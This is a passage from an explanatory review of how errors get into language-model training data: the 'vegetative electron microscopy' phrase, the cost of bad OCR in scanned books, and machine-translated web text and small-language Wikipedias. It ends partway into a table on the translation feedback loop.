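Language models may still have contributed, especially in papers written since 2023. Several causes could also have worked together. For example, a translator who doubted the phrase might have searched for it, found the bad scan of the 1959 paper, and decided that the term was real. Researchers could test the models' role directly by having them write or translate ordinary methods sections and counting how often the phrase appears, but Snoswell and colleagues do not report such a test.

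Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024, citing a compromised peer review process, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2024 paper as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria from date syrup. It later issued a correction.

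### Why removing the phrase is difficult

The bad scan and the bad translation would get past filters for different reasons. In an abstract with one mistranslated word, the rest of the text is normal. Suppose a model that takes context into account assigns "vegetative" a natural log probability of −12, compared with −2 for "scanning". In a 200-word abstract, the error lowers the average log probability by only 0.05 per word and raises the perplexity by about 5%. Many sound abstracts on unusual subjects would have higher perplexity.

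A page with merged columns has abnormal word sequences throughout, so a context-based filter is more likely to catch it than a unigram filter, which ignores word order. Deduplication is unlikely to replace the bad copy with a good one. If each printed line has eight words, reading across the columns breaks about half of the five-word runs that FineWeb2 compares. By the formula given earlier, deduplication would then match the two copies only about 0.2% of the time.

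Once someone has identified the phrase, a developer can search for it, but Snoswell and colleagues note that a simple keyword filter would also delete legitimate references to it, including their own article. Articles about the error may well outnumber the papers that contain it now, and the filter would remove their explanations that the phrase is nonsense. It would also miss variants of the phrase, such as one split by a line break.

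Replacing the phrase is no better, because the two errors need different corrections. In the Iranian papers, "vegetative" should be "scanning". In the 1959 paper, the two halves of the phrase belong to separate sentences, and the word after "vegetative" should be "cell". Automatically replacing the phrase with "scanning electron microscopy" would put a false statement into the 1959 paper, and would make the Retraction Watch article say that the name of a standard laboratory technique is nonsense.

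A larger limit is that keyword filters catch only errors that someone has already identified. The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool that checks 130 million articles a week, now looks for "vegetative electron microscopy" only because a reader happened to notice the phrase. The completion test can show roughly when an error entered a line of models, but it also requires knowing the error in advance.

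### Is the error permanent?

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. They suggest it may now be permanently embedded in these systems. The metaphor covers both web text and the models trained on it, but the case for permanence is stronger for the text.

Old text tends to stay online in its original form. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for errors with official corrections in European Union law, internet standards and retracted research, and found that they persist in public training datasets. One reason is that the correction is often a separate document. When the EU corrects a law, for instance, the original publication stays as it was, and a dataset built from it lacks the correction unless someone adds it. The errors in the *Bacteriological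 Reviews* scans are harder to fix. The printed text was right, so the journal has nothing to correct, and only someone who controls a digital copy can repair the scan.

Developers keep replacing models, and an error survives in a new model only if it is in the new training data, either in the original pages or in text that an older model wrote. After pretraining, developers also train models to give more useful and accurate answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that this later training reduces some errors learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers are much less likely to target an obscure phrase from a bacteriology paper, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both produced "vegetative electron microscopy" even after such training.

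The tests show that the error persisted from 2020 to 2024 in models from two companies. But all of those models came out before the phrase became widely known in February 2025. Newer models were probably trained on many articles that call it a mistake. They might still complete the 1959 passage wrongly but explain the error correctly when asked, since the two tasks depend on different contexts. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on models from 2025 and 2026.

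## Scanned books and the cost of bad character recognition

One misread phrase has almost no effect on a model's general ability, but millions of badly scanned pages can limit it considerably. The clearest measurement comes from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which announces a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Talkie is a "vintage" model, meant to know nothing about later events so that researchers can test whether it can predict them or arrive at later inventions on its own.

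Texts from 1930 were originally on paper, so people or software had to transcribe all the books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings in talkie's corpus. OCR quality therefore affects talkie far more than it affects a model for which old books are only a small part of the training data.

### What talkie's developers measured

In controlled runs, Levine and colleagues trained models on either conventional OCR text or human transcriptions. The OCR text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with regular expressions, which are patterns for finding and replacing strings of characters, raised this to 70%.

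They word the measure in two ways: as learning efficiency, and as performance for a given amount of compute. These sound alike but can mean very different things. If efficiency refers to compute, it is

efficiency = (compute needed with clean text) / (compute needed with OCR text),

where both models reach the same level of performance. A model's training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model of talkie's size uses about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2.0 × 10²², operations. The table applies the two percentages to a model of this size.

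| Training text | Efficiency | Clean tokens that 260 billion tokens are worth | Tokens needed to match 260 billion clean ones | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% | 260 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² |
| OCR, cleaned with regular expressions | 70% | 182 billion | 371 billion | 2.9 × 10²² |
| OCR, uncleaned | 30% | 78 billion | 867 billion | 6.8 × 10²² |

This assumes that the percentages hold at any scale, which may not be true.

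On this reading, OCR errors make the final model only slightly worse, because a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls slowly as compute grows. Uncleaned OCR wastes about 1.7 doublings of compute. If each doubling lowers the loss by 4%, the loss ends up about 7% higher than with clean text. Cleaning the OCR would reduce that gap to about 2%.

If the OCR-trained model instead reached 30% of the other model's performance, the damage would be much greater. On a test with four answer choices, guessing gives 25%. If the model trained on human transcriptions scored 60%, it would be 35 points above guessing. An OCR-trained model with 30% of that lead would score 35.5%.

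Talkie's other results fit the compute interpretation better. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute, but on FineWeb. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, though the gap roughly halved when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, which would be surprising if bad OCR had destroyed most of talkie's ability. They suspect that OCR accounts for some of the remaining gap and differences in subject matter for the rest. Comparing the models can't separate these two causes, because they were trained on different texts.

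Cleaning the text with regular expressions raised the figure from 30% to 70%, so a large part of the damage must have been regular enough for simple patterns to fix. Regular expressions can rejoin words split at the end of a line, delete page headers and strip out stray symbols, but they can repair misread letters only where the same misreading recurs. If the percentages refer to compute, the cleaning had the same effect as multiplying the training compute by 2.3.

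Levine and colleagues described this work only briefly and promised more detail later. They did not publish the error rate of the OCR text, the cleaning patterns or the size of the models they compared. The missing error rate is the most serious gap, because without it nobody can tell whether the 30% applies to a typical scanned library or only to a bad one. Outsiders also could not repeat the test on the same text. When talkie came out, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that its developers had released the model but not its training data.

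A successor at the level of GPT-3 was in training in April 2026, and Levine and colleagues hoped to release it that summer, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, and compares it with other vintage models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text. On text from before their respective cutoff dates, talkie needed 1.138 bits and TypewriterLM 1.235. The two models differ in size, corpus and cutoff, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of OCR.

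### Why misread letters cost so much

Part of the harm comes from misspelled words breaking into several tokens, because a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from character sequences that are common in ordinary text. Here is the sentence about Mrs. Thorne again, with a plausible division into tokens, though the exact splits vary between tokenizers.

| Version | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Mrs · . · Th · orne · left · the · bench · by · the · river · at · noon · . | 13 |
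| OCR | Mrs · . · Th · ome · le · fl · the · bench · by · the · ri · ver · at · noon · . | 15 |

The damaged sentence takes 15% more tokens than the clean one. "Pi&ure", an error Kanerva and colleagues found, would probably be split into three tokens, while "picture" is one.

The fragments are also less useful for training. A model trained on "lefl" learns that "fl" can follow "le", which is useless in normal English, and gets one less example of how people use "left". If the software misreads a rare word in five different ways, the training data contains five even rarer strings and little evidence that they are the same word.

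A rough calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose an intact word takes the usual 1.3 tokens, a damaged word takes three, and a share w of all words is damaged. The average is then

tokens per word = 1.3 + 1.7w.

A budget of 260 billion tokens covers 200 billion words of clean text. At a word error rate of 22%, the average for eighteenth-century books in Kanerva and colleagues' data, it covers 155 billion words, of which 121 billion are spelled correctly. The model therefore trains on about 61% as much correctly spelled text for the same compute.

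That loss is large, but much smaller than the 70% that Levine and colleagues measured for uncleaned OCR. Their scans may have been worse. Damaged context could also explain part of the difference, because a model learns less from an intact word when the words before it are garbled. If errors are scattered evenly and 22% of words are wrong, only 8% of words follow ten intact words. Even with 5% of words wrong, only 60% do.

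Real scans show some evidence of token inflation. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) processed 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library and scored how close the text came to 1.25 tokens per word. The English volumes scored 90.05 as raw OCR and 97.65 after cleaning. If the score is 125 divided by the number of tokens per word, the raw text had 1.39 tokens per word and the cleaned text 1.28, a difference of about 8%. The same calculation gives 6% to 7% for German, French, Italian and Spanish.

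These percentages understate the total inflation because both versions still contain the extra tokens caused by misread letters. The cleaning dealt mainly with broken lines and page elements such as headers, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues did not try to correct individual letters.

### An earlier experiment with paired models

Researchers knew before talkie that OCR errors change what a model learns. In *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) trained pairs of identical models from scratch, one on OCR text and one on a corrected version of it. The texts were in four languages and came from two competitions on OCR correction.

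| Language | Characters in the corrected text | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| English | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| German | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |
| Dutch | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |

The models were mostly older and simpler than today's. Some, such as Word2Vec, only assign each word a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. The others were BERT and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT.

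To compare the two models in a pair, Todorov and Colavizza took each word that both had learned and listed its k nearest neighbours in each model. They then calculated the share of neighbours that the lists had in common:

overlap = (neighbours on both lists) / k.

If two models share five of a word's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap is 0.5. The comparison used only words found in both versions of the corpus, which excluded most rare misreadings such as "lefl". It therefore mainly measured how OCR errors affected the vectors of correctly spelled words.

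The effect grew as OCR quality fell. For French, the best models agreed on more than 80% of neighbours when the lists covered the nearest 5% of the vocabulary. German models reached this level only when the lists covered 55%. The gap is larger than these figures suggest, because two random lists that each cover 55% of a vocabulary overlap by 55% on average, compared with 5% for the shorter lists.

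Simple models generally stayed closer to their clean-text counterparts than BERT and ALBERT did. The exception was German, which had the largest corpus and very poor OCR, and where BERT and ALBERT did best. Todorov and Colavizza thought corpus size might be the reason, but they could not confirm it with only four languages that differed in several ways at once.

The results show that the models diverged, but two models can disagree about a word's neighbours and still be equally useful. Training is also partly random, so even two models trained on the same clean text would disagree somewhat. Todorov and Colavizza did not report that baseline. They also noted that earlier studies had often found OCR text "good enough" for practical tasks such as classifying documents. Their largest corpus was tens of thousands of times smaller than talkie's, so their findings are useful mainly as history. Talkie's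 developers compared how efficiently models learned, which is much more direct evidence of how much bad OCR harms training.

### Cleaning scans without throwing them away

The simplest remedy is to delete every document that contains bad text, but with scanned books this is wasteful. No document in *Wieszcz-XIX*, the corpus of old Polish, was mostly noise, so the text was filtered line by line. Discarding whole documents would have removed a lot of good text to get rid of a little bad text.

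Lowry-Duda and colleagues argue more broadly against treating books like web pages. Their material comes from the collection that Harvard Library has scanned with Google since 2006, a project described in *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025). Developers have used these scans to train several models, including talkie and TypewriterLM, which took 97.7% of its tokens from them. The usual web pipeline would keep only English, discarding half the collection. It would also remove passages that appear in several books, leaving gaps in the books that lose them, and it often drops tables of contents, footnotes and indexes.

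Their alternative is to label most of this material and let each user decide. The pipeline marked 124 million duplicate paragraphs, for example, but left nearly all of them in place. It deletes only a few kinds of text outright:

| Step | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Pages scanned twice | 2.0 million pages removed |
| Hyphens at line ends | 2.3 billion removed, about 89% of those found |
| Running headers and footers | 273 million lines removed |
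| Page numbers | 434 million removed |

A simple rule that removes every hyphen at the end of a line and joins the two parts would be right most of the time, but it would also turn "mother-in-law" into "mother-inlaw" when the line ends after "in-". The pipeline therefore compares three options for each hyphen: joining the parts, keeping the hyphen, or keeping it and adding a space. It picks the one that looks most probable given the letter sequences in the same book and in other books in that language.

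These steps also make mistakes. The rule for removing page numbers looks for short lines of digits near the top or bottom of a page. In *The American Ready Reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables, the OCR had put every table entry on a separate line, so the rule mistook entries for page numbers and deleted an average of 8.7 lines per page.

For noise that no rule can describe, Lowry-Duda and colleagues scored each paragraph with a small language model. They used bits per byte, the measure in the comparison of vintage models:

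bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / (number of bytes),

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity depends on how a tokenizer divides the text, and dividing by bytes largely removes this problem, which matters in a collection with some 250 languages. Scoring 1.4 billion paragraphs took about 2,000 hours of GPU time.

The paragraphs with the highest scores were mostly garbled OCR, but the paragraph with the lowest score was also an OCR failure. The software had read one column of a patent index as a separate block, which produced a paragraph containing only the repeated phrase "General Electric Company". This repetition is extremely easy to predict, so a filter that removes only high-scoring paragraphs would keep the paragraph.

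Age is a bigger problem for a fixed cutoff. The median score per book falls from about 2.5 in the seventeenth century to 1.4 in the middle of the nineteenth and 1.0 in the middle of the twentieth. Older books have worse OCR, but they also have older spelling and vocabulary, which were rare in the scoring model's training data. A cutoff at 2.0 would remove most seventeenth-century books, including well-scanned ones. The likelihood filter in the Common Pile has the same weakness. Lowry-Duda and colleagues recommend comparing paragraphs within a book, and their ready-made plain-text version keeps paragraphs that score between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles for their volume.

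This is a sensible way to avoid penalising a book for its age, but it removes about a fifth of each book's scored paragraphs, whether the scan is perfect or terrible. Lowry-Duda and colleagues did not train language models on the different versions, so their case rests on text statistics and the value of the text that other pipelines delete. Talkie's result with regular expressions is better evidence that this kind of cleaning helps a model learn.

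### Correction by language models

A language model can correct misread letters that simple patterns miss, because it can guess the intended word from context. Kanerva and colleagues tested this on historical English and Finnish and found that the models reduced the character error rate in English but were not good enough for practical use in Finnish. The best open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, lowered the English error rate by 38.7%, and GPT-4o lowered it by 58.1%. If the average eighteenth-century scan in their data improved by the same proportions, its error rate would fall from 7% to about 4.3% with Llama or 2.9% with GPT-4o.

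These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But even a better model is limited if it has only the text and not the page image. It can easily correct "lefl" to "left", but it cannot determine that "Mrs. Thome" was Mrs. Thorne if the name appears only once, because Thome is also a real surname. When a line is too garbled to reconstruct, the model can either leave it alone or write something plausible. Writing something plausible lowers perplexity and the token count, so the text scores better on both measures even if the new words are wrong.

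Correction can also make random errors systematic. A scanner might misread a rare dialect word in ten different ways, and a correcting model might replace all ten with the same common word. Krestnikov's experiment suggested that a model later trained on the text may be more likely to learn the consistent error than the random ones.

### Reading the pages again

The most direct remedy is to redo the character recognition from the page images with newer software. FineBooks, a collaboration between the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, is testing whether open models can do this well and cheaply enough for whole libraries. *FineBooks* (Majstorovic and van Strien, August 2026) reports results for 14 permissively licensed models on 2,165 pages from six natural history books in English, French, German and Latin. Experts had transcribed these pages years earlier for an EU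 digitisation programme.

The best model, dots.mocr, reached 97.6% accuracy, and several others came close. Costs ranged from a few cents to a few dollars per thousand pages. At one dollar per thousand, redoing the OCR for all 386 million pages in the Harvard collection would cost about $386,000. FineBooks plans to start with about 200,000 items from the Biodiversity Heritage Library and publish the new text as open data.

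The 97.6% is "reading" accuracy, which treats a long s and a modern s as the same letter. Printers in 1708 used the long s, so a Latin book from that year has "Philoſophiæ" where a modern edition would have "philosophiæ", and the reading score accepts either. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* also gives each model a "diplomatic" score, which requires the original letter.

That seems right for training an ordinary language model, and the modern letter probably helps, since "philosophy" with a long s would break into more tokens. But Majstorovic and van Strien consider the models inadequate for scholarly transcription, partly because scholars need the text as the printer set it. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) similarly argues that OCR tools built to produce training data are often of little use in the humanities.

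Changing the words themselves is more harmful. Where the print is faint, a vision-language model might turn "shew" into "show", which would erase a real feature of the period's English, or read a smudged "the Great War" as "the First World War". For a model like talkie, the second mistake would defeat the purpose of filtering the training texts by date. Talkie already contains some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency because a few later texts got past the filter. Later knowledge inserted by a recogniser would be even harder to find, because the book's date would be correct. Levine and colleagues are developing their own "vintage" OCR system.

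The leaderboard also tracks two failures that occur on pages with little or no print. Some models invent text, and some get stuck repeating themselves, much as Whisper does with silence. Even a model that is excellent on full pages can do this. A book with many blank pages and illustrations could produce a lot of invented text, and the filters described earlier would probably keep it because it is fluent.

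### Is 97.6% accurate enough for training?

Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that current models are generally suitable for improving large open corpora such as the Common Pile. The accuracy figures support this, because the OCR text in such collections often comes from much older software. An error rate of 2.4% is about a third of the 7% that Kanerva and colleagues reported for eighteenth-century books, though the two figures come from different books.

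It is harder to establish whether even better transcription would help much more. At this rate, a page of 2,000 characters would have about 48 errors. In Kanerva and colleagues' data, the word error rate was about three times the character error rate, which suggests that 7% or 8% of words would be wrong. If we use 7.5% in the earlier calculation, a fixed budget would cover about 84% as many intact words as with clean text, compared with 61% for the old scans. But that calculation measures only part of the harm, and it assumes that errors break words into fragments, as old OCR errors do. When a vision-language model substitutes one real word for another, the error uses few extra tokens.

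The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed, because the leaderboard divides the total number of errors in the test by the total number of characters. If a page has about 1,500 characters, 2.4% comes to some 78,000 errors across the 2,165 pages. These could be spread thinly over every page, or all come from 26 nearly empty pages on which a model invented 3,000 characters each. In the second case, a pipeline could remove almost all the errors by detecting nearly empty pages.

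The 97.6% figure does not represent old print in general. The test used only six books, so the margins of error are wide, and FineBooks warns that small differences between models may be noise. The test also left out newspapers, handwriting, non-Latin scripts and Fraktur, the blackletter type used for most German books until the twentieth century. *Churro* (2025) compared open and commercial models on a more varied set of historical printed pages, and the best scored only 82.3%. That test is a year older and its scores may not be directly comparable, but scores on newspapers and unusual scripts are likely to remain well below 97.6%.

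Only a training experiment can show how much the remaining errors harm a model, and nobody appears to have published one for text from these newer systems. Talkie's two figures are the closest evidence, but without error rates they do not show where 97.6% would fall between 70% and 100%, or whether it would fall in that range. The FineBooks test pages hold only about a million tokens, too few to train a useful model. A better test would be to reread the scans of several thousand books that people have already transcribed by hand, using a vision-language model, and then train identical models on the old OCR, the new OCR and the human transcription. It should score factual questions separately from general prediction, because a plausible wrong word barely affects how well a model learns English but can teach it something false.

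## Machine translation on the web and in small Wikipedias

Machine translation on the web is harder to check than the text of a scanned book, which anyone can compare with an image of the page. Web pages are seldom labelled as human or machine translations, and many do not link to the original. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) worked around this in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. News reports have misreported the best-known figure on the subject, 57.1%, which comes from their study.

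### Grouping sentences by meaning

The study builds on ccMatrix, a collection of pairs of sentences in different languages that appear to be translations of each other. Its developers ran sentences from 32 crawls of Common Crawl through LASER, a model that turns each sentence into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language, so the developers looked for each sentence's closest neighbours in other languages and found 10.9 billion pairs. Each pair has a margin score, which is high when the two sentences are much closer to each other than to their other neighbours.

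Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into translation tuples, groups of two or more sentences in different languages with the same meaning. They worked from the highest margin score to the lowest, with three rules:

- If neither sentence was in a tuple yet, the pair became a new tuple.
- If one sentence was already in a tuple, the other joined it.
- If both were already in tuples, they skipped the pair.

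The English-Spanish pair "hello" and "hola" and the English-Portuguese pair "hello" and "olá" therefore become one tuple of three. Each sentence counts once, however many pairs it was in. Thompson and colleagues also dropped near-duplicates within each language, which mostly differed in punctuation or capitalization. This left 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, grouped into 2.2 billion tuples.

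The number of languages in a tuple is the multi-way parallelism of its sentences. Several other properties change with it:

| Languages in the tuple | Share of tuples | Share of sentences | Estimated translation quality | Average length of English sentences | English sentences classed as conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters | 29.9% |
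| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters | 40.1% |

### Why many languages suggest a machine

One reason to think that widely translated sentences come from machines is cost. A site owner who hires translators pays again for every language, while a translation plug-in can add dozens of languages for almost nothing. Translation quality also falls as the number of languages rises, which is what we would expect if machines translated these sentences.

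The quality scores come from CometQE, a model that compares a translation with its source and needs no human reference. Thompson and colleagues scored samples of a million sentence pairs in eight directions between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Pairs from tuples of eight or more languages averaged 6.2 points lower than pairs from two-way tuples. The difference was smallest from Japanese to English (3.3 points) and largest from Chinese to English (8.8 points). Shorter sentences do not explain the difference, because it also appeared among sentences of the same length.

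Some of these comparisons are indirect. If the original was English, the French and German sentences in a tuple are both translations, and they may differ more than a sentence and its direct translation would. But the scores fell slightly more between English and German than between French and German, so indirect comparisons can't be the main cause of the decline.

LASER scores are a second clue that highly parallel sentences may be machine translated. On professionally translated test sets, LASER placed the output of online translation systems closer to the source than the human translation, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Highly parallel sentences also have higher margin scores, as machine translations would. But this preference also weakens the study. LASER was used to choose the sentence pairs in ccMatrix, so it may have picked up machine translations more readily than human ones,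 making them look more common among translated sentences than they are.

The method has other weaknesses. LASER matches sentences by meaning and doesn't detect where they came from, so a short, common sentence such as "I love you" can form a large tuple even if native speakers wrote every version independently. The third merging rule can instead leave two halves of one large group as separate small tuples. Thompson and colleagues also measured quality only in five large languages, although their main conclusion concerns small ones.

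### What the 57.1% refers to

Of the sentences in translation tuples (sets of sentences that are translations of each other), 57% were in tuples covering three or more languages. The calculation excluded sentences with no translation. Digital Trends, in *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge*, misreported the figure as the share of content on the internet today that AI had written or translated.

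Most sentences have no known translation, at least in the large languages. In the crawls behind ccMatrix, 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of unique French ones had at least one translation. If 57.1% of those translated sentences were in multi-way tuples, the tuples would contain about 5% of all English sentences and 10% of all French ones. The English figure is probably lower, since large languages have less multi-way text than average.

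The 57.1% also includes original sentences. If each of the about 820 million multi-way tuples contains one original, the translations in them make up about 44% of the 6.4 billion sentences. Humans translated some of these, and machines produced some of the two-way pairs, so neither percentage measures the share of machine translations.

The figure comes from crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so it does not describe the web today. The study also did not look for text that AI had composed.

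### Why small languages have more of it

The ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix have an average parallelism of 4.0, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Much of this difference comes from how much text each language already has online. If someone translates a batch of articles into 50 languages, each language gains the same number of pages. Those pages are a tiny share of the German text online, but they can be a large share of everything online in a language with few websites.

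Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation accounts for a large fraction of the whole web in lower-resource languages. Their evidence for this is less complete than their evidence about translated text. They had the total number of sentences, which they needed to calculate the share that have a translation, for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages. The conclusion is an extrapolation for the other 36. LASER also misses more translations in small languages, which would make the measured share too low. Using Common Crawl may have made it too high, because the crawler follows links and many pages link to their own translations.

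All 90 languages are among the most common on the web, and translation software tends to cover them. The findings do not extend to the thousands of languages that no translation software supported at the time.

### The selection effect

Text that site owners translate into many languages differs from other text even before translation. English sentences in tuples of eight or more languages are 42% shorter than those in two-way tuples. They are also more predictable. Thompson and colleagues found that the perplexity of English sentences under GPT-2 fell as parallelism rose, even among sentences of similar length.

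The English sentences in these tuples are probably mostly originals, so their low perplexity comes mainly from the source text and doesn't show that translation software produces bland sentences. A perplexity filter would favour these sentences in English, and perhaps their translations too.

Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% of sentences found in two languages to 40.1% of those found in eight or more, while business, industry and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%. Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for 100 of the highly parallel sentences in the conversation category. Most came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation. Thompson and colleagues concluded that someone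 had probably produced the articles cheaply in English to earn advertising revenue, then machine-translated them to earn more.

The check covered only one topic, and the money motive is a guess, though a reasonable one. The topic is also broad. The linguists' instructions class a line of fiction about a warrior named Aiden as conversation and opinion, so very short sentences with no clear subject may have ended up there by default. Highly parallel sentences are shorter, so some of the rise could be due to their length. The web search is better evidence because it led back to whole articles.

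Better translation software would not remove this problem, because a worthless article is still worthless when translated into Swahili without errors. If a model learns Swahili largely from such pages, its Swahili training data contains little about law, business or local life.

Developers who deliberately translate text for training can choose good sources. Oepen and colleagues, for example, drew partly on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English web pages, for their translated corpus. The translations contain errors, but their sources are much better than those of the translations a crawler happens to collect. Experiments that train models on translated text, which a later section covers, often use material like this, so their results may be too favourable to apply to crawled translations.

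### Parallelism as a filter

Thompson and colleagues suggest using multi-way parallelism to filter training data, which has the advantage of not requiring the filter to find errors in the text. A fluent mistranslation passes a perplexity filter, but it can still be detected because versions of the same sentence exist in 20 other languages.

Removing every sentence found in three or more languages would delete 57.1% of the translated sentences, including many good ones. A threshold of eight languages would delete 11.7% overall, but far more in the small languages, where the average sentence appears in more than eight languages.

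Some of the best text in small languages is also highly parallel. People have translated the Bible into more languages than almost any other book, and the share of religious sentences in the study rose from 3.4% in two-way tuples to 5.4% in the largest. *FineWeb2* reports that Bible and Wikipedia sites supplied more than half the documents for 1,320 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script. For many of these, a strict parallelism filter could delete most of the human-written text unless it had a list of exceptions.

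The filter also misses machine translations into a single language. A Japanese patent that Google has translated only into English has a parallelism of two, the same as a novel carefully translated into one other language. A page translated with a chatbot for one group of readers also has a parallelism of two.

A page's code and address can also show that it was machine-translated, and checking them takes less computation than comparing text across languages. The developers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for recognising common translation plug-ins removed most of what they had scraped in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support. These rules work only on the raw page, before a pipeline strips out the code. The next section covers classifiers that use only the text.

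### A newer measurement from Yiddish

No one seems to have repeated the 90-language study on recent crawls. Later web surveys mostly measure something other than translation. Pew Research Center, for instance, estimated how many pages published since the release of ChatGPT were written by AI.

Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent audit in *MameLoshnLM*. Before building a Yiddish language model, they examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual relative of the C4 corpus. They looked for web addresses that contained a Yiddish language code and seemed to belong to one of many automatically generated versions of a site. This applies the idea behind multi-way parallelism to whole sites. They also ran a second language identifier and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

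| Type of document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The 29.8% is a minimum, because the address check would miss a machine-translated page on an ordinary site. Without the Hebrew and unclassified pages, the share of machine translations is 41%. The number of pages is small. In C4, the same 42,765 documents would be about one in 8,500.

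The new audit examined an older corpus, mC4. Its developers described it in 2021, so its pages are about as old as those in the 90-language study.

Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. Katz and colleagues also found that these words made up 10.2% of the text from native sources but only 3.6% of the machine-translated pages. Where a Germanic synonym exists, a translation system can use it and produce a sentence that is understandable but sounds foreign.

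Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, also underused Hebrew-origin words when it translated English into Yiddish. They made up 1.6% of its content words, about a quarter of the 6.2% in the human versions of the same sentences. In the machine-translated pages, they appeared at about a third of the native rate.

Standard translation scores barely reflected the loss. The number of expected Hebrew-origin words in a translation correlated only weakly (0.23) with its score from COMET, a metric from the same family as CometQE. The quality scores in the 90-language study may have missed similar losses.

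The match between the pages and the model is suggestive but does not prove that one caused the other. Llama's training data is not public in detail, and a model trained on little Yiddish of any kind might use German vocabulary anyway. When Katz and colleagues trained Llama further on a mixture of mostly native Yiddish, the rate rose to 4.7%, which shows that native text helps. They would have needed a second model, trained on the same native text plus the translated pages, to measure how much those pages hurt.

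### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia can be an unreliable source of clean text in small languages, though developers tend to treat it as clean, for instance when they set filter thresholds. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025), Jacob Judah described editions in which people who did not speak the language had posted large numbers of machine-translated articles.

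The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest example of machine translation harming a small edition. When Kenneth Wehr took over running it, he began by deleting nearly all of it. The Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing language editions, agreed to close it on 12 September 2025. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, describes most articles as short or unintelligible. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. The machine-translated text came first from experimental Greenlandic systems and later from tools such as Google Translate, and it often made no sense.

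MIT Technology Review audited the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages told Judah that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know their editions well, but nobody has published a systematic count to support their estimates.

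*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) compares how Wikipedia editions describe the same concepts. Chen checked the histories of 889 articles for signs of automatic production. An article was flagged if someone had created it with Content Translation, Wikipedia's own translation tool, if an account with a bot-like name had created it, or if such accounts dominated its recent edits. Chen flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European languages.

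The Swahili figure is close to the volunteers' estimates but doesn't measure the same thing. Content Translation gives an editor a draft to correct, so a flagged article may be good, and a bot may fill in a template without translating anything. But the flags also miss translations pasted in from other tools. Chen also chose well-known concepts such as chemical elements and democracy, which may be more likely than local subjects to have translated articles.

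Even a few bad articles can matter because the training corpora for these languages are so small. Three-quarters of the language-script pairs in *FineWeb2* have no more than 1,000 documents each. One active contributor with a translation tool could write a good part of such a corpus in a month. It is less clear how often Wikipedia dominates, because the count of 1,320 combines it with the Bible. Wikipedia has little more than 300 language editions, so the Bible must account for most of that count.

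### The feedback loop

Judah's article describes a loop. Translation tools produce bad pages in a small language, AI developers train new models on those pages, and people use the new models to produce more bad pages. The evidence for each link varies:

| Link | What people have observed | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
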